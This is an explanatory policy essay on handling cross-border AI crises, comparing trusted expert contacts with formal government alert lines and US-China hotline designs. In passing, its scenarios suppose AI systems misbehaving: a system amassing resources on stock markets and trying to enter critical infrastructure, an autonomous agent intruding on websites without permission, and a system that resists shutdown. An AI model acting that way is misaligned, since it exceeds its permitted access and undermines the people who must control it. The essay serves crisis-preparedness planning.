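# Direct contacts between people and institutions as the basis for handling AI crises that cross borders

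## What is proposed and the terms it uses

When an AI system causes harm in several countries at once, the affected governments have to work out what happened, warn one another and agree on a response, often before anyone knows the cause. One proposal is that they should first turn to existing contacts between officials, regulators and technical experts who know their counterparts abroad, and between offices with standing links to each other. On this view, governments should know whom to call, and especially whether that person is competent and honest, before an emergency such as a power grid failure.

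AI Safety Asia (2026), a non-profit that works with officials across Asia, argues that governments should build trusted networks before a crisis, and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), wants a regional liaison network for AI crises. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, also recommends back-channels between diplomats and networks between experts, but as part of a list of six measures that includes draft treaties and tools for shutting models down. Few people would object to officials knowing each other, but there is disagreement over whether such contacts should take priority over formal alert systems and legal duties when money and attention are short.

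### What makes a crisis transboundary

The terms come from research on crisis management. Boin, Cadar and Donnelley (2015), in *Understanding Transboundary Crisis Management*, define a crisis as a shared perception of a threat to something fundamental in a society, which calls for urgent action under deep uncertainty. Because the definition requires urgency, a gradual loss of jobs to AI would count only if people widely felt that something had to be done very soon. Deep uncertainty means that nobody has reliable information about the causes, consequences or remedies. The definition covers threats of any origin, so a crisis can start with a malfunctioning AI model, a hurricane or a hacker.

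A transboundary crisis is an urgent threat that spreads across countries or sectors, so that no single authority can handle it alone. Cabane (2022), in *Transboundary crisis management*, credits Boin and Ansell with a shorter definition, a crisis that "crosses geographical and/or policy boundaries". Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010), in *Managing Transboundary Crises*, used pandemics, cyber attacks and long failures of critical infrastructure as examples, and asked what administrative mechanisms such events require. "Transboundary" can mean that several authorities have a say in a crisis or that its harm spreads from one place to the next, and the two need not occur together. A faked speech may embroil two governments without the harm spreading further, while a computer worm involves several authorities and also spreads.

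SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in 2002, is the standard example of a crisis that crosses borders. Boin (2009) recounts in *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management* how it spread from southern China to at least 37 countries while doctors still understood little about it. Fewer than a thousand people are known to have died, but the outbreak hurt travel and tourism, damaged Toronto's reputation and forced the Chinese authorities to rebuild their crisis management.

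AI failures can also spread across borders. Many services depend on a handful of model providers, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider it possible that a simultaneous failure at the main ones would bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution in many countries. But not every AI problem that crosses a border is a crisis. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI after its chatbot ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. That was an AI incident, meaning an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. It was serious for the mayor, but it did not require urgent contact between governments.

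Ownership of a crisis is less clear. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, writes that a transboundary crisis involves many offices at once and nobody can say which should lead. AI supply chains make this worse. In another of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US developer, and the chatbot gives out wrong health information. The firm answers to its own government, but the developer's legal obligations are unsettled. Yet another party may hold the facts. According to the same Chatham House paper, regulators mostly depend on what AI companies report about themselves or on access that the companies grant voluntarily. A government could therefore accept full responsibility for a crisis and still lack the information to manage it.

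Wilkinson and colleagues also borrow a division of AI risks by cause into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, the last of which arises from society's dependence on AI. The three can look identical from outside for hours. If a country's payment system stops, the cause could be an attack, a model that has begun to make errors, or an outage at a provider abroad. Each calls for a different response, and a government that mistakes a malfunction for an attack may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

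The crisis literature describes these difficulties well but offers less evidence about what overcomes them. Boin, Cadar and Donnelley acknowledged in 2015 that Europe had experienced few transboundary crises, and they assumed that such crises would become more common. There is even less evidence on AI crises, which is why evidence from epidemics, cyber attacks and nuclear rivalry matters here. AI Safety Asia holds that AI makes existing kinds of crisis faster and larger but does not create entirely new ones.

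The same literature also explains why someone would rely on personal contacts. Boin observed in 2018 that states usually remedy confused authority either by putting one body in charge or by coordinating. Governments rarely hand power to an international body in the middle of an emergency. Coordination may work, but it needs a degree of "instant trust", a willingness to take the first step without being sure that the other side will reciprocate. People who have never worked together often lack this trust. The proposal assumes that long acquaintance makes the first step easier, which might well be true, but Boin did not test it.

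### Who talks to whom

Contacts exist at three levels, and each is useful for different things. Leaders and ministers can make decisions that nobody below them can, such as holding back a military response, keeping an ambassador in place, or stating publicly that the other country is not to blame. They can learn about intentions from their counterparts but very little about technical causes, since a president who explains why a model issued a particular command is repeating a briefing.

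Offices include regulators, computer emergency response teams (CERTs) and AI safety institutes. CERTs handle cyber incidents for a country or organisation and exchange warnings with their peers. AI safety institutes, some of which are now called security institutes, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Depending on its powers, an office can order a bank to disconnect a system, demand records from a company or warn every hospital in the country. It can learn from its counterparts abroad which systems have failed there and which repairs worked. Offices also continue to operate when their staff leave. But an office must obey the law on what it may share, and it cannot speak for its whole government.

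Individual experts can often find out the most about a failure, but they have almost no authority to make decisions. Two engineers can compare logs, rerun the same inputs and establish within an afternoon that failures in their two countries involve the same version of the same model. Their statements do not bind anyone, and an expert who shares too much may break an employer's rules or the law.

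Boin noted in 2009 that many pivotal crisis decisions come from parts of the response network other than its leaders. Boin and colleagues nevertheless assume that political leaders play an essential part in creating the network, because it "is unlikely to evolve by itself". Both claims can be true if leaders give the permissions in advance and other people use them. The same framework divides crisis management into seven tasks, from detecting the threat to accounting for the response in public. Contacts matter mostly for two of them, coordination and sense-making, which means gathering and sharing information until everyone has the same picture.

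Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks bring officials together with outsiders such as academics, former officials or company staff. Track 2 talks involve only outsiders, who can speak freely and make no commitments. A report from the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) considers whether informal diplomacy that includes outsiders could help where official processes on AI risk are slow and trust is low. Tracks are easy to confuse with levels. An evaluator from a government institute speaks at track 1 and an evaluator from a university at track 2, though they may have the same training and the same doubts about a model. A track also describes only the meeting, not whether the people who met there can reach each other at any hour.

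### The vocabulary of channels

A channel is a standing way for named people or offices in different countries to reach each other, with agreed habits or rules for its use. A hotline is a channel that governments reserve for urgent messages, usually between leaders or militaries, and it may carry only text. A point of contact, or focal point, is the office or person that a country names to send and receive messages about one kind of event. A country can name someone simply by listing them in a directory, even if they have never met any of their counterparts. Supporters of trusted contacts use that term to mean more than a directory listing.

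Notification means telling another government or institution about an incident that may affect it. A trigger is the agreed description of an event serious enough to require notification. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that triggers work in practice only if governments are clear about what counts as an incident, including patterns of incidents, and about who holds which data at each stage. Access to data matters because a ministry cannot tell that a trigger has been met if only a company knows the relevant facts.

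Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident and whether anyone intended it. With AI, this requires identifying both which system acted and whose instructions, if any, it was following. Courts also use the word for assigning legal responsibility, which can take years, but officials in a crisis need a provisional answer within hours. They also need authentication, which is proof that a message comes from the person or office named as its sender.

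Two terms describe work done between crises. A confidence-building measure, such as advance notice of an exercise or a visit to a facility, lowers the risk that one side will misread the other but does not go as far as a treaty limit. In joint testing, institutes from several countries evaluate the same AI model together, which AI Safety Asia values for the trust it builds as well as for the measurements. In American documents from 2026, "super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's official term for AI, including for its dialogue with China, and does not imply a system beyond human ability.

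### Three scenarios from New Delhi

On 17 February 2026, AI Safety Asia and two partner organisations discussed three scenarios with officials and researchers at the India AI Impact Summit. The registration form for *AI Crisis Diplomacy* describes a 55-minute closed-door session, and the organiser's press release describes each scenario in a single line. The details and questions below therefore elaborate on those lines and are not a record of the discussion.

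The first scenario is a deepfake, a synthetic recording of a real person, that damages relations between countries before anyone has checked it. Suppose a clip shows a defence minister threatening a neighbouring state. The neighbour's government would first ask whether the minister said it. The minister's staff may know at once, so this is the scenario where a call between people who know each other could help most and fastest. But a government might also deny a genuine recording that embarrassed it, so the neighbour will want stronger evidence than a denial, such as the minister's whereabouts that day, the original footage if the clip reuses any, or signs of synthesis that its own analysts can check. Both sides would need to ask when the other will speak publicly and whether it has already moved troops. They can find out later who made the forgery, but they need to verify the caller's identity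 immediately, because anyone able to fake the minister's speech may also be able to fake the minister's voice on the phone.

In the second scenario, an AI-enabled cyberattack cascades across jurisdictions, and the first questions are ones that ministers cannot answer for each other. The CERT in the first country hit has to tell the others which systems the attackers entered, how they got in and what traces to search for. The others have to say whether they see the same traces and since when, because the earliest sighting may point towards the source. Because the attack uses AI, they also need to know which model is carrying it out, through whose account, and whether the developer can cut off access. If the servers are in yet another country, they need to know whether the police there will switch them off or keep them running as evidence. Leaders then have to ask whether they are dealing with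 a government's operation, criminals on its territory or a system that has departed from its instructions. Even an honest government may not know, and telling others that it is still finding out is useful only if they have some reason to believe it.

In the third scenario, an autonomous system runs infrastructure in one country from computers in another and harms a third. Suppose software in a data centre in country B balances country A's electricity supply, and its commands black out a region of country C. C has to ask A whether the operator can take manual control and how that would affect A's own supply. It has to ask B whether the data centre can halt the software, whether B's law allows anyone to order this at a neighbour's request, and whether the logs will survive. B has to ask A what else depends on the system, since a shutdown that restores power in C might cut it in A. Because the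 operator answers to A, the computers are in B and the damage is in C, no government can fully describe the problem without the other two. Good contacts could help them assemble that description quickly, but would not give B the legal power or technical means to halt the software if it lacked them.

### Four views

People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what to build first. Supporters of trusted contacts would start with people, repeated meetings and joint tests, because they expect a warning from a stranger to be answered slowly. Those who favour a formal alert line argue that acquaintances change jobs, so they would start with named points of contact, agreed triggers and staff on duty at all hours. Others want binding duties and technical safeguards first, including reporting rules for companies and the shutdown protocols that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, because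 governments can't share information they don't have. Sceptics doubt that any channel works between rivals, who may leave a call unanswered or use it to mislead.

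## The case for trusted contacts between people and institutions

Governments had plenty of places to discuss AI in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian, all 193 UN member states held a first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, and the International Telecommunication Union ran two further conferences. None of these meetings by itself gives an evaluator in Jakarta a particular person to call in Tokyo on a Saturday night. AI Safety Asia places the gap in "operational channels between those responsible for technical evaluation", not in the design of diplomacy. It points out that governments already cooperate across borders on pandemics and cyber attacks, but argues that for AI they lack the trust that would let regulators "pick up the phone, compare signals,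 and verify before escalation spirals".

AI Safety Asia organises and raises money for meetings meant to build such trust, so it has an interest in the conclusion. In its funding appeal for the New Delhi session, it asked for $60,000 to cover the session, two or three closed-door follow-up calls and a private memo. It hoped for three or four concrete proposals, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker. Its press release, published thirteen days after the session, mentions no such proposal, although one may have followed in private. The target also fits this argument poorly, because a government can back a proposal without anyone becoming easier to reach in a crisis.

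Audrey Tang made a more specific proposal at the same session for a regional liaison network that would extend two existing bodies. These are FIRST, a global network of incident response teams, and APCERT, which gives CERTs in the Asia-Pacific a framework of trusted contacts. Governments could widen the mandates of these teams, put AI specialists inside them, or appoint separate liaison officers who join the same networks. This would add expertise as well as reach, since a team that can trace a computer worm may have nobody who can tell a sabotaged model from one that is making mistakes. In Tang's words, the network "does not require political alignment. It requires technical trust." Taiwan has an obvious reason to prefer cooperation on those terms, since it has no seat at the United Nations.

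There is some evidence that trust between technical experts can survive a political dispute. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, trust between European and American cyber experts stayed robust after Washington used an export control to cut off access to a frontier model, and more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. The think tank credits years of joint operations and intelligence sharing for this trust. But these experts worked for allies, and the dispute was about access to a product. The case for trust between rivals rests mostly on hope. In *Do AI summits work?* (2026), Chatham House expects small, scientist-led gatherings, including ones that Chinese researchers attend, to have "a strong depoliticizing effect".

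Chatham House recommends both expert networks and back-channels. Experts could work outside the constraints of national politics and ordinary diplomacy, while decision-makers would use back-channels to respond quickly and directly once a crisis has begun. The main example of contact between experts is the response to WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre exchanged information about it quickly and informally. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that informal coordination by experts was enough because the crisis was limited and did not need negotiation between leaders. If they are right, trusted contacts suit a contained technical failure much better than one that sets off a financial panic or a military alert.

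Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes the most demanding version, a standing Rapid Response Network of the AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China included. Members would have a binding duty to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. The proposal combines institutes that already do research together with the kind of deadline that supporters of a formal alert line want. That deadline is too slow for some crises, since a government may decide within an afternoon how to answer a forged speech.

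### Why a known counterpart would help

The case for trusted contacts starts with the problem that officials may not know what is causing a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran three simulated crises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members while criminals carried out large-scale cyber attacks using FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed model. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

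Each government in such a position holds some of the evidence. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes how every group involved in AI-enabled cyber attacks sees only a fragment of the chain. It considers the lack of evidence on actual misuse a bigger problem than a lack of capability. Comparing fragments can narrow down the causes quickly. Suppose that hospital software fails in two countries but works normally in a third, and all three use the same AI model. None of the three governments could identify the likely cause alone, but if they find that only the first two countries installed an update on Thursday, the update becomes the leading suspect, and nobody has had to disclose anything very sensitive.

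Existing procedures often do not cover what has happened. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a round-the-clock contact network, but, as Just Security points out, only parties to the convention can use it, and only for certain kinds of police cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has similarly said that near misses may not trigger any reporting requirement, even when other countries could learn from them (speech of 28 October 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). Two people on the phone can describe whatever they see, including new kinds of events that existing reporting forms were not designed for.

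The officials in the European exercises asked for better procedures, with thresholds that governments agree on in advance and international frameworks that could start working quickly. The exercises are therefore stronger evidence of the problem that trusted contacts are meant to solve than of trusted contacts as the solution. Shamir and colleagues did not compare groups that knew their foreign counterparts with groups that did not.

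Formal clearance is slow even where a procedure exists. A statement about the cause of an incident may need approval from a technical agency, its lawyers, the foreign ministry and a minister, and each has reasons to wait for more certainty. In the exercises, international negotiation was too slow to help during the crisis. Tang contrasts diplomats who think in years with crises that unfold in milliseconds. Phone calls are also too slow for such crises. In Tang's example, the flash crash of 2010, American markets plunged and recovered within minutes, before any two regulators could have had a useful conversation. Contacts can only influence what people do in the hours after such an event, when they might blame the wrong country or shut down the wrong system.

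Finally, a known counterpart will supply partial information that a stranger would withhold. Early observations are risky to share because they may be wrong, the recipient may leak them, and a foreign government may treat a guess about a faulty model as an admission of liability. Two people who have worked together can estimate these risks. The sender remembers whether the recipient kept earlier guesses private, and the recipient has some idea how often the sender has been right when saying "probably". Both also expect to need each other's help again.

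This step is the most important to the case and has the least direct evidence. It is a plausible account of how people behave, but neither AI Safety Asia nor Tang compares calls between acquaintances with calls between strangers. There is also evidence that acquaintance is not enough. NATO members have worked together for decades, yet an observer at a recent exercise found that their teams fell short of the coordination a real crisis would need, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank. He said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined remotely from their home countries and had difficulty synchronising their responses across time zones.

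### What such a channel requires

The person who answers needs roughly the same job as the person who calls. Otherwise the call passes from office to office, or reaches someone helpful who has no access to the facts. This is already a problem between the United States and China. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* of how the two powers might tame AI, describes a Chinese system with no specialised central body for AI safety. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the planning commission share oversight, while many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. The main American testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute, and this must limit what the American centre could contribute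 to a shared investigation.

The engineer who serves as the contact also needs authority to speak before full clearance, because getting a ministry's approval for every statement would make direct contact as slow as going through the ministry. A government could write down in advance what the contact may disclose in the first hours, such as whether the same symptoms have appeared, since when, and in which version of the software. It could also tell its partners that these statements are provisional and not binding. Without these permissions, two offices can each have part of the answer but be unable to combine them until both get approval.

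A shared vocabulary also prevents misunderstandings. If one team calls any unintended action by an AI agent a "loss of control", and another uses the phrase only for a system that resists shutdown, the second team may mistake a routine report for a catastrophe. Agreeing on terms seems to be one of the easier tasks. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for the Geneva Graduate Institute. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, they concluded that governments could soon cooperate on shared risk categories and incident reporting, since neither requires them to reveal sensitive details. Wong likewise suggested that like-minded countries start a pilot by agreeing on incident categories, then work out how to exchange the information securely.

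Even contacts who trust each other need a legal basis for sending a company's logs abroad. Lawyers on both sides have to agree beforehand which records may cross the border and who may see them. Otherwise, the contact will know what happened but be unable to prove it. Chatham House proposes giving governments an emergency power to request data quickly on reasonable grounds, within data protection rules. It also proposes that companies share any information that has no security or competition implications. The logs that explain a serious failure may not qualify, because they could well reveal how the model works.

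A backup route is necessary because the incident may disable the usual one, or the only person who knows the number may be unreachable. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favour a "network of networks" for AI governance partly because it can route around a failure at any single point, as they explain in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. Their argument concerns standards and institutions, but it also applies to emergency calls. A sensible arrangement would have a second person in each office, a second means of communication, and a third country that both sides can reach. Political disputes can also close a route. In The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, asked for channels that "remain open, even when competition is intense". An office that talks to its counterpart only through the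 embassy will find this difficult once the ambassador has been withdrawn.

The evaluators' findings then have to reach the people who make decisions. Evaluators in two countries might establish that a blackout was a malfunction while their ministers prepare to retaliate for an attack. The risk is real if Wilkinson and colleagues are right that the diplomats who would negotiate on AI are largely unaware of its implications. They propose placing staff of the AI safety institutes close to the centres of political power and giving the institutes formal roles in a crisis. A simpler precaution would be for each evaluator to know one diplomat by name, and for that diplomat to have seen a technical report before the first urgent one arrives.

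If a channel leaves out the AI companies, the governments using it will have to do a good deal of guessing. In the European exercises, governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the proposed alert system between Washington and Beijing. Companies have been included before, in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which brought firms, US agencies and international participants together for two rehearsals of AI security incidents. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, planned to write a playbook based on them. Yet the experts whom Ebner and colleagues consulted ranked companies lowest of all the actors they assessed, largely because of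 their profit motive and lack of transparency. A company's engineers should therefore be included in the channel, provided that others can check what they report.

Small states need a place in these networks too, both for fairness and because an attacker may first try a technique where defences are weakest. The earliest traces may therefore turn up in a country that no network includes. Such countries may not be able to pay for their own institute. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe argued that middle powers and countries of the global majority could pool their resources. A shared regional desk with a few evaluators would be one way to do this.

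### The forged speech, hour by hour

The forged clip of a defence minister from the New Delhi scenarios shows where a prior contact would make a difference. In this illustration, with invented times and events, the clip appears on a Saturday evening while the minister is on a long flight, and the neighbouring country's cabinet will meet four hours later to decide whether to send troops to the border.

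| Time after the clip appears | Without a prior contact | With a prior contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The neighbour's duty officer rings an embassy switchboard and then sends a formal query. | An analyst at the neighbour's AI institute messages a counterpart from an earlier joint test. The counterpart replies that no such speech was on the schedule and starts looking for source footage. |
| 2 hours | The minister's press office drafts a denial, which the lawyers and the foreign ministry want to see. The neighbour's detection software gives conflicting results. | The counterpart sends a recording of a press conference from March. The neighbour's analysts find that the gestures and background match the clip and that only the mouth and voice differ. |
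| 3 hours | Opposition politicians in the neighbouring country demand a response. | They demand one here too. The analyst passes the finding, marked as provisional, to a diplomat whom she knows. |
| 4 hours | The cabinet has heard nothing from the other side and takes the silence for confirmation. It sends troops. | The cabinet has a page of evidence in front of it and postpones the decision until morning. |
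| 6 hours | The official denial arrives. The minister's generals now want to match the deployment. | The official denial arrives and agrees with what the neighbour's own analysts found. |
| 12 hours | Analysts establish that the clip is a forgery, but neither army wants to withdraw first. | Both governments publish the March recording next to the clip. |

The official denial arrives at the same hour in both versions of the scenario. The contact helps only because its first informal message gets evidence to the cabinet before the denial arrives and before the cabinet decides. The contact would have been too late if the neighbour had sent troops within thirty minutes, and unnecessary if the cabinet had met on Sunday, because the denial would have arrived by then. A well-staffed formal line might also have shortened the gap between the two messages by producing the denial in two hours.

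The neighbour also needed to trust the counterpart very little, because the counterpart told the analysts where to look and they checked the footage themselves. This is the most favourable kind of case, since the counterpart would have gained nothing by lying. If the forger had generated the whole scene from scratch, the analysts would have had no March recording to find, and the counterpart could have offered only a schedule and an assurance. And if the minister had really made the speech, an official under pressure from superiors could have used the same friendly channel to buy time.

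Citizens in both countries also have to learn that the clip is false. Tang recommends a verified channel for this, modeled on Taiwan's 111 service, which sends official text messages from a dedicated number. Each message shows the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number. Such a channel would help a government calm its own population, which makes it easier for its cabinet to wait, but it would do little to persuade a foreign cabinet.

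### Turnover, secrecy and exclusion

When people leave their posts, the trust they have built with their foreign contacts is lost to the office. Ministers lose elections, diplomats rotate, and AI companies recruit evaluators from the institutes. Tang argues that the response to an AI crisis "cannot depend on heroic improvisation" and needs cross-border mechanisms that belong to institutions. In practice, each office could have two or three contacts, bring successors into the calls before their predecessors leave, and keep a written history of past exchanges. Successors would still have to build their own friendships after being introduced, but an office can also earn a reputation if its warnings have been accurate for years.

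I think this reply largely works, but it moves the proposal towards its main rival.

Once an office has listed its contacts, named their deputies and written a handover procedure, it has built part of a formal alert line. The remaining disagreement is over whether to fund the visits and joint work or the duty roster first.

The objection to secrecy is harder to answer. Chatham House wants diplomatic back-channels to operate "away from political pressures and scrutiny", and in the same chapter wants scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency for emergency powers. Both are reasonable, but they conflict when a private call leads a government to switch off a service that thousands of people depend on. Wilkinson and colleagues also report critics' complaint that the emergency response to the 2007–08 financial crisis entrenched the dominance of technocrats and financial regulators.

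Supporters can reply that contacts should exchange facts and leave decisions to officials who answer to a parliament or a court. Each office could log its calls, keep the log confidential during the crisis, and let an independent reviewer read it afterwards. Kerry and colleagues offer ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, as proof that a technical network can become accountable. After the US government decided to give up its role, a new scheme made ICANN's board answerable to "the stakeholders of the internet". Kerry took part in that process, first as an official and later as a lawyer at a firm that advised on the plan, so he knows it well but is not a detached witness. An improvised network in its first crisis would also lack the time that ICANN had to redesign itself.

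Networks of trust also leave people out. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) objects that Southeast Asia is about to run American and Chinese AI systems in its banks, public offices and infrastructure but has no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing. The proposed network of institutes would be only slightly more inclusive. Its proposed members include Singapore but not Malaysia or Indonesia, the two countries that banned Grok outright, and none are from Africa or Latin America. Exclusion can have lasting effects. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, countries left out of the negotiations after the financial crisis had the new rules imposed on them.

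Regional networks are the usual reply. Tang proposes one, and the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) reports that participants at a 2026 event in Dalian called for region-wide information sharing and crisis coordination on AI incidents. Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, which drew on six round tables that AI Safety Asia organised, likewise treats Southeast Asia's absence from global discussions as a problem the region's own governments can help correct. Wong also suggests starting with a small group and admitting others later.

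People speak frankly in a small group partly because it is small, so adding members could make them more guarded. Officials in the European exercises faced this problem when they discussed whether to restrict threat intelligence to trusted partners or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. A network could send brief warnings to every country and share the technical detail with only a few. A hospital in an excluded country would then at least know to disconnect a system, but its government would not know why and would have to act on the word of people it had never met.

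## The case for a formal alert line between governments

Supporters of a formal alert line do not want a warning to depend on whether one evaluator knows another. If governments agreed beforehand on what should trigger an alert and what it should contain, an evaluator could warn a stranger, who would still know what the message meant and what to do with it.

An official line can also let one government assure another that an AI incident is not a deliberate attack. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that Washington or Beijing currently has a way to give that assurance if AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure. An engineer can tell a friend abroad what the agents did, but only a government can state that it did not send them. The statement may be false, though a government probably risks more by lying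 officially than an engineer does by lying to a friend.

Agreed triggers also make silence easier to interpret. Without them, a government that hears nothing from abroad after an attack can't tell whether its neighbour is hiding something, has noticed nothing, or thinks the matter too small to mention. If both have promised to report attacks of that kind, the government can rule out the last explanation, but not the other two.

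### Three designs for Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposals concern the United States and China. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) takes its models from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet embassy had relied on a runner to take its telegrams to the Western Union office. In 1971 the two governments added an agreement that emphasized using the hotline to report accidents with nuclear weapons and also covered warnings of planned missile launches.

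Ruhl proposes much the same for AI. The United States and China could open a new line for civilian and military AI, or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines, a hotline between the capitals from 1998 and a telephone link between the militaries from 2008. An "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" could also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Ruhl compared this notice requirement to a 2023 American executive order under which companies had to warn their own government, but the requirement has become harder to secure since the Trump administration rescinded that order (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

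Ruhl gives two scenarios, and a hotline suits the first better. In that one, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the craft does next is unintended. A line between commanders could carry that message well, because it is short and the sender knows it is true. In the second, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Ruhl thinks the two governments might have only minutes to respond. Two presidents could do little in that time unless engineers had already told them what to ask for.

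Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, find the existing lines between the U.S. and Chinese governments inadequate in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. They published their provisional recommendations, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A call on the line between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice. The people on existing lines lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents. Political disputes have also disrupted the lines.

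The proposed alternative is a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts and kept in use through routine exchanges. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups, and unintended effects across borders, but not attacks that one government attributes to the other. This restriction keeps accusations off the channel, but it is hard to apply in the first hour, when nobody knows whether an intrusion is an accident or an attack. A duty officer would have to be free to report the symptoms and let other officials argue later about whether the event belonged on the channel.

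Elmgren and Koh also expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. They see signs that both do in Washington's new interest in overseeing advanced models after the American company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If only one government came to fear such incidents, the other could still demand concessions.

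The third design, from the same institute, is a standing forum. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings at which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information on risks and domestic rules, write notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. They adapt this structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

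A forum cannot take urgent calls at any hour, so it does not replace an alert line. It does supply the triggers for using the line and a review of whether each message was accurate and arrived in time. Ruhl's hotline would be the quickest to announce, since the two governments could add a clause on AI to existing lines. But for an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital network, Elmgren and Koh's channel looks more useful, because it would connect people who can read the logs.

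### The parts of a working line

Either harm or an AI system's behaviour could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Triolo's trigger allows an earlier warning, because investigators can often see an intrusion before they can measure the damage, but it would also produce many more alerts.

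Numerical thresholds do not settle which incidents should trigger an alert. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated memo, would require a report when an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The financial threshold is low for two economies of this size, and a single fraud could exceed it. Yet an agent that quietly read a university's files, the trigger Triolo considers likely, might meet none of the three conditions. It might not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition either, which covers events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

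Gomez and Machado offer a way around this problem with a framework that rates harm on a five-level scale. An incident below the threshold can still qualify if countries need to coordinate to contain its spread, or if irreversible harm has consequences beyond the country where it happened. Near misses can justify an alert when they reveal a risk that other countries or developers share. Governments using an alert line based on this framework would send a full notification for dangerous events and a lower-grade message for the rest. They would send a lower-grade message about the quiet agent in the university, unless it was still spreading.

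The memo's list of what a message should contain is a sensible start. It covers the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its effects, planned follow-up, and a model card, which is a developer's description of a model. A model card will not help much in the first hour, and an unreleased model may not have one. The list also omits what the sender is asking of the recipient and what the sender does not know. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a shared template from existing classifications, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. Officials are less likely to misread each other if they tick the same boxes in two languages than if they have to translate a paragraph overnight.

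Two deadlines matter, one for sending the message and one for acknowledging it. The memo allows 48 hours for a report. China already sets much shorter deadlines at home. Its infrastructure operators have an hour to report a relatively serious cyber incident, and the department that receives a report of a more serious one has 30 minutes to pass it on, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*. Beijing could learn of a grave incident within 90 minutes and still comply with the memo if it told Washington two days later.

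An acknowledgement can be faster still, because it means only that a named person has read the message and taken charge of it. Neither Ruhl nor Elmgren and Koh propose a time limit for acknowledgements. Without one, a sender who hears nothing for an hour can't tell whether the recipient is investigating, asleep or refusing to answer, and doesn't know when to try another route.

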